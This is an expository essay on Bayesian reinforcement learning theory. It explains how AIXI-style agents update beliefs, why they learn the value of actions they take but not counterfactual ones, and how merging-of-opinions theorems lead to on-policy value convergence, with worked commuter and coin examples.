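# Why a Bayesian agent learns the consequences of the actions it takes and not of those it never tries

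## How a Bayesian agent predicts, acts and learns

A Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that does not know what kind of world it is in. It starts with a set of possible worlds and a degree of belief in each, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as it gains experience, and chooses actions according to the reward it expects given its current beliefs. The model is part of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward. In the general version of that theory, the world may be partly random, the agent may be unable to observe most of the world's state, and there may be traps that no later action can undo.

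The theory grew out of work on pure prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a forecaster for sequences of symbols that averages over every program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight. This forecaster observes the sequence but takes no actions. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), Hutter combined it with decision theory, which determines how to act once the probabilities are known, to obtain an agent that also acts. Hutter calls this agent AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

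### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. For example, a commuter might drive to work each morning by either a bridge or a tunnel, and get a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. After two days, the history might be "bridge, on time, tunnel, late".

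A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every history. Two examples are "take the bridge with probability 0.7 every morning" and "take the bridge until the first late arrival, then the tunnel for good". An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action. The true environment is written μ. Leike's doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which sets out most of these definitions, lets both rules depend on the whole history. The definition therefore allows an environment in which the tunnel closes forever after the first crossing, as well as one in which every day is like the last. A percept may not depend on future actions.

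Suppose the commuter considers two environments, in both of which the days are independent of one another:

| Environment | On time by the bridge | On time through the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ν₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. This is the history distribution, written ν^π. For a history h = a₁e₁…aₜeₜ of actions a and percepts e, with hₖ for the part before step k, it is a product with one factor for each move:

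ν^π(h) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · ν(e₂ | h₂a₂) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ) · ν(eₜ | hₜaₜ)

If the commuter takes the bridge with probability 0.7 every morning and ν₁ is the environment, the two-day history above has probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.1512.

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so one can collect the factors into two groups, as Kim and Lee (2026) do in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Write π(h) for the product of all the policy factors and ν(h) for the product of all the environment factors. Then

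ν^π(h) = π(h) · ν(h)

which in the example is 0.21 × 0.72. The number ν(h) is the probability of the percepts when somebody supplies the actions from outside. It is not the probability of the history as a whole, because an environment assigns no probabilities to actions.

### The mixture

The agent does not know μ. It has a countable class of candidate environments and a prior weight w(ν) above zero for each, and it predicts with their weighted average, the mixture ξ:

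ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h), summed over all candidates ν

With weights of one half on ν₁ and ν₂, the mixture gives a 0.75 chance of arriving on time on the first morning by the bridge and a 0.4 chance through the tunnel. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* that a mixture of environments is itself an environment, so the agent can predict and plan in it as if it were a single world. They add that, unlike in ordinary Bayesian sequence forecasting, every prediction also depends on the agent's own actions.

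### Value and the choice of actions

Agents in this theory usually care more about near rewards than distant ones. A discount function attaches to each time step k a number γₖ, zero or larger, such that all the numbers together have a finite sum. The value V of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history that ends just before step t, is the expected discounted reward from then on:

V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

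The expectation is over the futures that π and ν produce together, and the division keeps the value between 0 and 1. For a commuter who takes the bridge every day, the value is 0.9 in ν₁ and 0.6 in ν₂ under any discount function, because the expected reward within each environment is the same every day.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a chosen small share of the discounted reward. Under geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the step before, the horizon never changes. With a fraction of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry all but 1 per cent, and with 0.99 it takes 459 steps. Under some other discount functions, the horizon grows over time. If step k counts for 1/k², an agent at step t has to look about 99t steps ahead to cover 99 per cent. Some theorems about learning hold only if the horizon stays bounded.

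A Bayesian agent follows a policy that has the highest value in the mixture ξ. That value includes what the agent can gain later from information it acquires now, so the agent will try an uncertain action if the expected benefit of knowing more outweighs the reward it expects to lose by trying it. The commuter with the two environments above has no such reason to try the tunnel, because the bridge does better in ν₁ and equally well in ν₂. Taking the bridge every day is therefore optimal on these beliefs.

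AIXI is the Bayesian agent whose class contains every environment that a computer program can specify (strictly, every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). Its prior favours simple environments by giving each environment ν a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits. AIXI's environments may be semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends and no further percept comes. No program can compute AIXI exactly, but Veness and colleagues built a runnable approximation that uses a much smaller class of environments and samples possible futures instead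 of enumerating them. Program length also depends on the machine that runs the programs, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly.

### How evidence moves the weights

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the candidate gave to what happened, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. What happened is the whole history, actions included, so the probability to put in is ν^π(h). The posterior weight of ν, its weight after the history h, is

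w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν^π(h) / Σ w(ρ) · ρ^π(h)

= w(ν) · π(h) · ν(h) / Σ w(ρ) · π(h) · ρ(h)

= w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where the sums run over all candidates ρ. The policy factor π(h) is the same number whichever candidate one considers. It stands in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. An environment's weight therefore changes only through how well that environment predicted the percepts that followed the actions the agent took. It rises if the environment gave those percepts more probability than the mixture did, and it falls if the environment gave them less.

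For the commuter's two days (bridge, on time, tunnel, late), ν₁(h) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and ν₂(h) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so equal prior weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A second commuter, who takes the bridge with probability 0.1 instead of 0.7, is less than half as likely to see this history. If it occurs, the second commuter's weights also become 0.75 and 0.25.

Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013) state in *ABC Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that gives the observed history a nonzero probability leads to the same posterior. This holds even when the policy depends on the whole history so far, as a learning agent's policy does, provided that the prior over environments does not depend on the policy. An agent that treated its own choice of policy as evidence about the world would break that assumption. The policy cancels out in exact Bayesian updating, but the approximate method that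 Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis propose has to keep track of it. That method simulates histories from candidate environments and keeps the candidates whose histories resemble the real one, and it cannot simulate a history without a policy.

The weights can settle in the right place only if the true environment μ is in the class. The grain-of-truth assumption says that μ has a prior weight above zero. If the commuter's roads really behave like ν₁, the assumption holds with weight one half. If the bridge is really on time three days in four, the assumption fails, since neither candidate matches. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so an environment that starts at weight zero stays there whatever the evidence. A positive weight also guarantees that ξ(h) is at least w(μ) · μ(h) for every history h, so with a weight of one half the commuter's mixture never gives a history less than half its true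 probability. With a class as large as AIXI's the assumption is mild, at least for a world that does not contain agents like AIXI itself. Leike notes that the current theories of physics are computable and that nothing suggests the universe is not.

We can measure how far a prediction is from the truth by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose ν₁ is the true environment. For tomorrow's arrival by the bridge, the mixture gives 0.75 before any evidence and ν₁ gives 0.9, so the distance is 0.15. After the two days above, the mixture gives 0.825 and the distance falls to 0.075.

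The distance depends on how many future days it covers. Between ν₁ and ν₂ it is 0.3 for one day on the bridge and 0.45 for two. For an endless run of days it is 1, because the long-run share of punctual arrivals would be 0.9 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, which is enough to distinguish them with certainty. The distance is useful for agents because values lie between 0 and 1, so two history distributions at distance d give values that differ by at most d.

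### What the agent does decides what it sees

The policy affects what the agent learns because its factors help determine the probability of each history. Once the history is fixed, those factors cancel in Bayes' rule, and the policy has no further effect on learning.

A weather forecaster gets the same data whatever it believes, because its forecasts don't affect the weather. If one forecaster expects a dry October and another expects a wet one, they still read the same rain gauge every morning. If both their priors give the truth some probability, learning from this shared data corrects both forecasters' predictions. Theorems on the merging of opinions make this precise.

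The commuter's beliefs do affect the record. Suppose workmen have rebuilt the tunnel so that it now gets every driver to work on time, and the commuter gave this possibility some prior weight, but too little to make a trial trip worth the risk of arriving late. The commuter then takes the bridge every day, and the record fills with bridge crossings. From these, the commuter learns a great deal about the bridge but nothing about the tunnel. If two candidates differ only about the tunnel, the ratio of their weights never changes.

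Histories that the agent's own policy produces are on-policy, and histories or actions that it does not produce are off-policy. An action that the agent takes only occasionally, but keeps taking, is still on-policy. For a commuter who never enters the tunnel, entering it is off-policy, and its consequences are counterfactual. In practical reinforcement learning, the same terms describe algorithms. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it currently follows, while an off-policy algorithm follows one policy and learns the value of another.

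Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, a result they credit to Hutter's 2005 book, but "generally not the value of counterfactual actions that it does not take". Hutter had argued in 2000 that AIXI would behave optimally in any computable environment, but by 2015 Laurent Orseau had shown that it does not come to act optimally in all of them. Leike and Hutter trace such failures to too little exploration, which leaves the prior's bias in place indefinitely. As Leike explains, the agent receives no evidence about what would have happened had it acted otherwise. A Bayesian agent can therefore predict everything it observes correctly and still be wrong forever about which action is best. Without correct predictions about the actions it rejects, it has no good reason to be confident that its policy is the best one.

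## Two forecasters watching the same coin

A Bayesian agent that takes no actions is just a forecaster. Suppose it watches someone toss a coin repeatedly. It believes that the chance of heads on every toss is either 1/3 or 2/3, and it gives each possibility a weight of one half.

A record of n tosses with k heads has probability (2/3)^k · (1/3)^(n−k) if the chance of heads is 2/3, and (1/3)^k · (2/3)^(n−k) if it is 1/3. When we divide the first number by the second, the powers of three cancel, and the odds in favour of 2/3 are

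2^k / 2^(n−k) = 2^(2k−n) to 1

Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. After 20 heads in 30 tosses, the difference is 10 and the odds are 1,024 to 1. The forecaster now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.6663. If the true chance is 2/3, the error is about 0.0003.

A second forecaster watches the same coin but starts at 99 to 1 against 2/3. The same 30 tosses also multiply its odds by 1,024, to about 10 to 1 in favour. The table shows both forecasters over a record in which two thirds of the tosses land heads.

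| Tosses | Heads | First forecaster's weight on 2/3 | Second forecaster's weight on 2/3 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.9990 | 0.9118 | 0.0872 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.999999 | 0.99991 | 0.00009 |

The last column is the total variation distance between the forecasters' predictions for all future tosses, which equals the difference between their weights on 2/3. The event "the long-run share of heads is 2/3" is certain for one kind of coin and impossible for the other, so each forecaster gives it a probability equal to its weight on 2/3. Their probabilities don't differ by more on any other event.

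A misleading record can push both forecasters the wrong way. Ten heads in 30 tosses would leave the first forecaster at 1,024 to 1 in favour of 1/3. If the true chance is 2/3, this happens about 0.015 per cent of the time. At that chance, the lead of heads over tails grows by an average of one every three tosses, so a run of bad luck only delays the forecasters in reaching the right answer.

### The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins

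In 1937, Bruno de Finetti described a case in which shared evidence brings forecasters' predictions closer together, and Leonard Savage discussed the idea in 1954. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem in 1962.

Let P and Q be two probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. P is the process that really produces the record, and Q is the forecaster's distribution. (They play the parts of μ and the mixture ξ, with no actions.) P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that Q gives probability zero also has probability zero under P. In other words, the forecaster has not ruled out anything that might actually happen. If this condition holds, then P-almost surely

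sup |Q(A | x₁…xₜ) − P(A | x₁…xₜ)| → 0 as t → ∞

where the supremum runs over all events A. "P-almost surely" means that the records along which the distance fails to vanish have, taken together, probability zero under P. The events include those that depend on the whole infinite future. When the distance vanishes in this way, Q merges strongly with P.

P can also be another forecaster's opinion instead of the truth. The theorem then implies that the holder of P should expect the two opinions to converge. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that merging holds under both agents' probabilities if each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. The two forecasters in the table meet this condition because each gives some weight to both kinds of coin. The condition fails if the first forecaster is paired with a third who is certain that the chance of heads is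 1/3. The third expects the first to come to agree with it, but the first sees only an even chance that they will agree, because if the coin favours heads, the third will never change its forecast.

### Why the distance vanishes

The proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio

Mₜ = P(x₁…xₜ) / Q(x₁…xₜ)

If Q is a mixture that contains P, then by Bayes' rule Mₜ is the posterior weight of P divided by its prior weight. The ratio starts at 1. On the forecaster's own probabilities, its expected value after the next observation is always its present value, since

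Σ Q(a | x) · P(a | x) / Q(a | x) = Σ P(a | x) = 1

where the sums run over the possible next observations a. A process with this property is a martingale. Suppose the first forecaster has seen one head, so that its weight on 2/3 is itself 2/3. It gives the next toss a 5/9 chance of heads, which would raise the weight to 4/5, and a 4/9 chance of tails, which would lower it to 1/2. The average is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3, exactly where it started. A forecaster may expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction.

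A martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability one. If it kept swinging between a low and a high value, a gambler could make unlimited expected profit from a fair game by buying at the low and selling at the high, which is impossible. The limit, f, is random because it depends on the whole sequence. For the first forecaster, f is 2 on sequences that the heads-favouring coin produces and 0 on those of the other coin.

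Absolute continuity makes f the density of P with respect to Q, so we can get the P-probability of any event by integrating f over that event under Q. Without absolute continuity, part of P's probability would sit on sequences where Mₜ grows without limit, and the integral would leave that part out. Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) states that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if and only if the inverse ratio Q(x)/P(x) has a limit above zero, P-almost surely.

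Once the record x₁…xₜ is in, the density of P's predictions relative to Q's is f/Mₜ. Total variation distance is half the average amount by which such a density differs from 1, so

distance = E[ |f − Mₜ| given x₁…xₜ ] / (2Mₜ)

with the expectation under Q. It remains to show that the numerator goes to zero while the denominator does not. For the numerator, fix an earlier time s. By the triangle inequality it is at most

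E[ |f − Mₛ| given x₁…xₜ ] + |Mₛ − Mₜ|

As t grows, the record includes more of the sequence, and both terms tend to |f − Mₛ|. So in the limit the numerator is at most 2|f − Mₛ|. This holds for every s, and Mₛ tends to f as s grows, so the numerator tends to zero. These limits hold with probability one under Q, and therefore under P, because P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The denominator tends to 2f, and f is above zero P-almost surely, because the P-probability of the set where f = 0 is the integral of f over that set under Q, which is zero. So the distance tends to zero P-almost surely.

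When the first forecaster puts weight w on the true coin, Mₜ is 2w and the formula gives a distance of 1 − w. After 20 heads in 30 tosses, this distance is 1/1,025.

### What the forecaster needs beforehand

The usual way to secure absolute continuity is dominance. Q dominates P if there is a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every finite record x. The inequality then extends to all events, so any event with Q-probability zero also has P-probability zero. A mixture dominates each of its candidates, with the candidate's prior weight as c, so a grain of truth is enough to guarantee absolute continuity. Dominance also keeps the likelihood ratio Mₜ at or below 1/c, which is 2 for the first forecaster and 100 for the second.

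Absolute continuity is slightly weaker than dominance. For example, a coin might land heads with probability 2/3 until its first tail and be fair from then on, while a forecaster believes it is fair throughout. After 20 heads in a row, the forecaster assigns the record 0.3 per cent of its true probability, and longer runs make this fraction as small as we like, so no constant c works. But a tail eventually comes with probability one, and from then on the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right.

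The martingale argument still holds when the probability of the next observation depends on the entire record, so the proof doesn't require one toss to resemble another. Hutter stresses that the result needs no independence, stationarity or ergodicity. (A process is stationary if its statistics don't shift over time, and ergodic if a single long record is enough to reveal its statistics.) His examples of cases that violate these conditions include an asteroid impact or a major volcanic eruption that permanently changes the climate. The theorem covers such cases as long as the forecaster has given the true process some weight.

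A forecaster can give the correct probabilities without being able to identify the true process. In an example adapted from Hutter, the true process is one of two candidates. Under both, the first toss is fair and, if it lands heads, all later tosses are fair too. If it lands tails, the probability of heads on later tosses is 1/3 under one candidate and 2/3 under the other. A forecaster that starts with equal weights on the two will keep them equal forever if the first toss lands heads. Its predictions will still be correct, because the candidates differ only about what would have followed a tail.

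Averaging over candidates isn't essential either. The main theorem in Hutter's paper is about a forecaster that uses minimum description length, predicting at each step with the single candidate that gives the shortest code for the data and the model together. Its predictions merge strongly with the truth whenever the truth is in its countable class, even if it switches candidates infinitely often.

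### How much the conclusion covers

"All ravens are black" is a claim about infinitely many birds, but an observer can see only finitely many. Suppose an observer gives a weight of one half to the hypothesis that every raven is black and one half to the hypothesis that each raven is black with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After n ravens, all black, the weight on the first hypothesis is 1/(1 + 0.9ⁿ), which is 0.74 after 10 ravens, 0.995 after 50 and 0.99997 after 100. If all ravens are black, the observer's probability for the claim tends to 1. By the theorem, the same is true for any prior that makes the true distribution absolutely continuous with respect to the observer's distribution, however many rival hypotheses the prior contains.

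The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but dominance does give a bound for predictions of the next toss alone. The expected value under P of ln Mₜ is at most ln(1/c), and it equals the sum, over all the tosses so far, of the expected divergence of the forecaster's prediction from the truth. By a standard inequality, the squared distances for the next toss, summed over all time, therefore have an expected total of at most ½ ln(1/c), which is 0.35 for the first forecaster and 2.3 for the second. In a world without chance, if the forecaster always predicts what the larger share of its remaining weight favours, every mistake removes at least half of that weight. The forecaster therefore makes at most nine mistakes if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand.

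No such bound exists for the infinite future. Hutter's example has two hypotheses, "ones for ever" and "n ones and then zeros for ever". If the second is true and both start with equal weight, the distance over the whole future stays at one half for n steps and then drops to zero. The theorem guarantees that opinions merge, but since n can be any number, the prior weights alone put no limit on how long that takes.

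### Coins of any bias

Kalai and Lehrer (1994), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, proved that absolute continuity is also necessary, provided that the forecaster gives every finite record some probability. Suppose Q gives probability zero to an event A that has positive probability under P. No record can raise a probability of zero, so Q(A | x₁…xₜ) stays at zero. But along the sequences in A, P(A | x₁…xₜ) tends to 1, so the distance also tends to 1.

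This is a problem for one of the oldest forecasting rules. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace considered somebody who knows nothing about a coin and spreads belief evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. After n tosses with k heads, this forecaster puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 heads in 30 tosses, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is 21/32, or 0.656. If the true bias is 2/3, the error is about 0.01. Whatever the true bias is, the error goes to zero as the share of heads in the record approaches it. But the forecaster gives probability zero to the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 2/3", because an even spread over infinitely many biases leaves no probability for any single one. Under the true coin, that event has probability 1. The distance over the whole future is therefore 1 at the start and remains 1 after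 any number of tosses.

The likelihood ratio grows without limit here. The forecaster's probability for a particular record with k heads in n tosses is 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n,k)), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to place k heads among n tosses. It follows that

Mₙ = (n + 1) · (true probability of exactly k heads in n tosses)

For 20 heads in 30 tosses, the ratio is 4.7. The probability of any exact number of heads shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n, so the ratio grows roughly as the square root of n. If two thirds of the tosses land heads, the ratio is about 46 after 3,000 tosses and about 460 after 300,000.

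The failure also shows up in finite predictions if they reach far enough ahead. Suppose a coin has landed heads 20 times in 30 tosses, and we want to predict the share of heads in the next 10,000. Given the true bias of 2/3, the share has about a 95 per cent chance of falling between 0.657 and 0.676. Laplace's forecaster gives this range a probability of only about 9 per cent, because it is still unsure of the bias and so spreads its prediction much more widely. The effect is starker with ravens. After 100 black ravens, the rule gives a 99 per cent chance that the next is black, but only a 50 per cent chance that the next 100 all are, and about 1 per cent for the next 10,000. It gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero, even after a million black ravens.

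No prior can fix this for every coin at once. For each bias r, there is an event that the long-run share of heads is exactly r. These events are mutually exclusive and there are uncountably many of them, but a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many mutually exclusive events. Every forecaster therefore fails to merge strongly with most biases. Restricting the candidates to a countable class, such as the biases a computer program can calculate, avoids the problem for coins in that class. Hutter calls countability the most severe restriction on his result.

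Laplace's forecaster does achieve a weaker kind of merging. Q merges weakly with P if, for every fixed number d, the distance between their predictions of the next d observations goes to zero P-almost surely. Laplace's rule achieves weak merging for every bias of the coin. Once the record is long enough, its predictions are good for the next 10 or the next 10,000 tosses, but they are never good for all horizons at once.

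*Compatible Measures and Merging*, by Ehud Lehrer and Smorodinsky, defines an even looser condition, almost weak merging, in which the forecaster may keep making bad predictions forever as long as the share of bad predictions tends to zero. Suppose that a coin always lands heads, and that a forecaster predicts heads with certainty except on tosses 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it puts the chance at one half. It never stops making these errors, so it does not merge weakly, but it makes only six in the first million tosses. Solomonoff's forecaster merges strongly with every process that a program can compute, and it merges almost weakly even with a coin whose bias no program can compute.

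The growth of the likelihood ratio separates these cases:

| Kind of merging | What the forecaster comes to predict well | The ratio P/Q along the record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every event, including those about the infinite future | Stays bounded | Two candidates, one of them true |
| Weak | Any fixed number of observations ahead | Changes at each step by a factor that tends to 1 | Laplace's rule, any bias |
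| Almost weak | The same, except at a vanishing share of times | Grows more slowly than exponentially | Doubts on tosses 10, 100, 1,000 and so on |
| None | Nothing reliably | Grows exponentially | Certainty that a coin with bias 2/3 is fair |

The conditions for strong and almost weak merging are close to both necessary and sufficient. For weak merging, the condition in the table is sufficient, and a slightly weaker form of it is necessary.

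How much errors in forecasting the distant future matter depends on what the forecasts are for. Somebody who bets on the next toss loses very little by using Laplace's rule instead of the true bias. An agent that evaluates a policy over an unlimited horizon may need strong merging, because the policy's value can depend on events arbitrarily far in the future. Game theorists have used both kinds of merging to study players who learn to predict one another in repeated play.

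### Opinions that never merge

Blackwell and Dubins assumed that probabilities are countably additive, meaning that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational preference, the standard foundation of Bayesian decision theory, guarantee this only for finitely many events. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) showed in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that the difference matters.

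In their example, recast here for a coin, the chance of tails on toss k is 1/2^k, so tails soon becomes rare. A forecaster gives probability one half to this account and one half to the possibility that the coin breaks after some toss and lands tails from then on. If the coin breaks, it must do so after some whole number of tosses, but the forecaster gives each particular number probability zero. This is possible only if the forecaster's distribution is finitely additive but not countably additive.

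If the coin never breaks, the forecaster learns nothing about whether it will. The chance that a break came within the first t tosses is a sum of t zeros, so after any finite number of tosses the forecaster believes that a break, if there is one, is still to come. Both accounts therefore give every finite record the same probability, and the weights never move. The event "heads comes up infinitely often" has probability 1 on the true account, but the forecaster always gives it probability one half, even though it gives the true account a weight of one half. Under countable additivity, some particular break times would have positive weight, and each toss without a break would count against the account in which the coin breaks.

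Pomatto and colleagues also worked out which opinions merge with every opinion compatible with them. For sequences of two outcomes, these are the opinions under which every event can be approximated as closely as we like by an event about finitely many outcomes. They include all countably additive opinions and some others. The mixtures that define AIXI and similar agents are countably additive sums, so the counterexample does not apply to them, but it shows that Savage's axioms alone don't guarantee that opinions merge.

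The same paper connects merging with the problem of exposing fake experts. A tester asks a self-declared expert for a probability distribution over the whole future and wants a test that an honest, informed expert is likely to pass. If the expert may state any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, an ignorant expert can pass any such test with nearly the same probability as an informed one by choosing at random among suitable opinions. If the expert must state an opinion with the merging property, there is a test that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing.

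### Bets in place of a true process

In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2024), Vladimir Vovk objects to a different part of the theorem. He points out that its Bayesian reading concerns only one forecaster's belief that the other's forecasts will approach its own. He also finds absolute continuity too restrictive. Two forecasters might agree about everything except two events, with each forecaster giving a one-in-a-million chance to the event that the other gives no chance. Neither distribution is then absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the theorem does not apply to them.

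Vovk replaces the true process with a game. At every step, two forecasters publish probabilities for the infinite future and sell tickets at those prices. A ticket on "the next two tosses are heads" pays 1 if that happens and costs the probability the forecaster gave it. A player called Sceptic starts with 1 unit of play money against each forecaster and must never go into debt. If Sceptic's capital against a forecaster grows without limit, that forecaster is discredited. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or at least one forecaster is discredited. This holds whether or not the outcomes come from a probability distribution.

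Suppose that one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 1/3 and the other always gives it 2/3. Sceptic bets against each of them using the normalised geometric average of their forecasts, which here is 1/2. If the toss lands heads, Sceptic's capital is multiplied by 1.5 against the first forecaster and by 0.75 against the second. If it lands tails, the factors are swapped. Either way, the product of the two capitals is multiplied by 1.125. After 100 tosses the product has grown by a factor of about 130,000, so at least one of the capitals has grown by a factor of more than 360. If the forecasters keep disagreeing this much, Sceptic will eventually discredit at least one of them, however the coin lands.

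An earlier paper of Vovk's, *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, covers only forecasts of the next observation and gives exact formulas. In one of them, the logarithms of the two capitals add up to a measure of the forecasters' total disagreement so far. His result for the infinite future has no numerical bound, which he calls a big disadvantage inherited from Blackwell and Dubins and a problem for further research. The game also does not determine which forecaster will fail, and both may. If one is known to be reliable, the result comes close to the older theorem, because the other must either converge to the reliable one or lose.

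### Records that the process does not generate

The classical theorem allows exceptions that have probability zero under P. If the coin alternates between heads and tails forever, starting with heads, the first forecaster's odds alternate between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, and its distance from the coin with bias 2/3 alternates between 1/3 and 1/2. This is not a counterexample, because a coin with bias 2/3 produces that sequence with probability zero.

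As Hutter notes, merging applies to every possible next observation, so along the records that the process produces, the forecaster comes to know the chance of tails even on tosses that land heads. It need not learn what would have followed a different record, like the one that began with a tail in the example of the two candidates. The guarantee covers only the records that the true process generates, and it holds for those P-almost surely. An agent's own policy helps determine which records can occur.

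## A universal mixture estimating the value of its own policy

When a forecaster starts to act, its record becomes a history of actions and percepts that depends partly on its own policy. The theory of merging still applies if we treat each action and the percept that follows it as one symbol, because the theory makes no assumption about where the symbols in a sequence come from.

A policy π has value V_μ^π in the true environment μ. An agent following π does not know μ, so it estimates this value with V_ξ^π, the value of π in its mixture ξ. On-policy value convergence means that the difference between the two values goes to zero along the histories that π produces in μ. The proof for a Bayesian mixture assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture gives μ positive prior weight.

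### From a grain of truth to the right value

The grain of truth guarantees that ξ(h) is at least w(μ) · μ(h) for every history h. Multiplying both sides by the policy factor π(h) turns this into a statement about history distributions:

ξ^π(h) = π(h) · ξ(h) ≥ π(h) · w(μ) · μ(h) = w(μ) · μ^π(h)

So ξ^π dominates μ^π, which makes μ^π absolutely continuous with respect to ξ^π. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, ξ^π then merges strongly with μ^π.

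It remains to get from predictions to values. A value is the expectation of the normalised discounted reward, a number X between 0 and 1 that depends on how the future turns out. The expectation of such a number is the average, over all thresholds u between 0 and 1, of the probability that X exceeds u. For each threshold, "X exceeds u" is an event, and two distributions at distance D can't differ by more than D on any event. Their averages therefore differ by at most D as well, and

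|V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h)| ≤ D(ξ^π, μ^π given h) → 0, μ^π-almost surely

Leike proves the theorem by this route.

The commuter considers ν₁, where the bridge is on time 90 per cent of the time, and ν₂, where it is on time 60 per cent. Suppose ν₁ is true and the commuter takes the bridge every morning. A policy's value in a mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the candidates. If ν₁ has weight w, the estimate is 0.9w + 0.6(1 − w), which is 0.3(1 − w) too low. The distance over the whole future is 1 − w, so the gap is always 30 per cent of the largest gap that the inequality allows.

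| Mornings | On time | Weight on ν₁ | Estimated value | Gap to the true 0.9 | Distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.906 | 0.872 | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

The theorem also covers agents whose behaviour changes as they learn. A policy is a rule for all histories, so "take whichever road looks better on the evidence so far" is a single policy, even if it switches roads many times. π can therefore be the policy with the highest value in the mixture, which means the best value a Bayesian agent believes it can get approaches the value it actually gets.

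### Convergence in mean and almost sure convergence

Hutter's 2005 book contains an earlier version of the theorem. Leike explains that this version holds only for the Bayesian mixture and establishes convergence in mean, meaning that the expected size of the gap at step t goes to zero as t grows. Leike's 2016 version covers every predictor whose history distribution merges with the true one. It establishes almost sure convergence, meaning that the gap goes to zero along every individual history except for a set of histories with total probability zero.

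Suppose, for example, that the gap at step t were one half with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, and otherwise zero. The expected gap, 1/(2t), would go to zero. But the sum 1/t + 1/(t+1) + … is infinite however late it starts, so with probability one there would always be another gap of one half to come, though the first million steps would contain only about 14 on average. The gap would therefore converge to zero in mean but not almost surely. Since values lie between 0 and 1, almost sure convergence implies convergence in mean, so Leike's result is the stronger of the two.

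### When the horizon has to be bounded

Because strong merging covers the whole future, the proof works for every discount function, including those under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

Under weak merging, predictions become accurate only for any fixed number of steps ahead, so convergence of the value estimate requires a bounded effective horizon. Suppose that at every time, the next H steps carry all but a share ε of the discounted reward. Later rewards add between 0 and ε to both the estimated and the true value, so leaving them out changes the gap between the two by at most ε. The rest of the gap is at most the distance between the predictions for the next H steps, which goes to zero under weak merging. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the whole gap goes to zero.

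If the horizon grows without limit, the estimate can stay wrong forever. Suppose a bridge never closes and always gets the commuter to work on time, so the true value of taking it is 1. The commuter believes a closure would be permanent and uses Laplace's rule to predict one. After t − 1 open mornings, the rule gives a chance of 1/(t + 1) that the bridge closes on morning t. The chance of a closure within any fixed number of mornings shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the predictions merge weakly with the truth. On morning t, the commuter's probability that the bridge will still be open on a later morning k is t/(k + 1).

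If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, the commuter's estimate on morning 1,000 is about 0.99, and it keeps rising towards 1. If day k counts for 1/k², the estimate approaches one half, because most of the mornings within the horizon are so distant that the commuter expects a closure before then. More open mornings do not move the estimate towards 1, because the horizon grows in proportion to the number of open mornings observed.

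Almost weak merging guarantees even less. With a bounded horizon, the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero, but large gaps may keep appearing, less and less often.

### Predictors other than the Bayesian mixture

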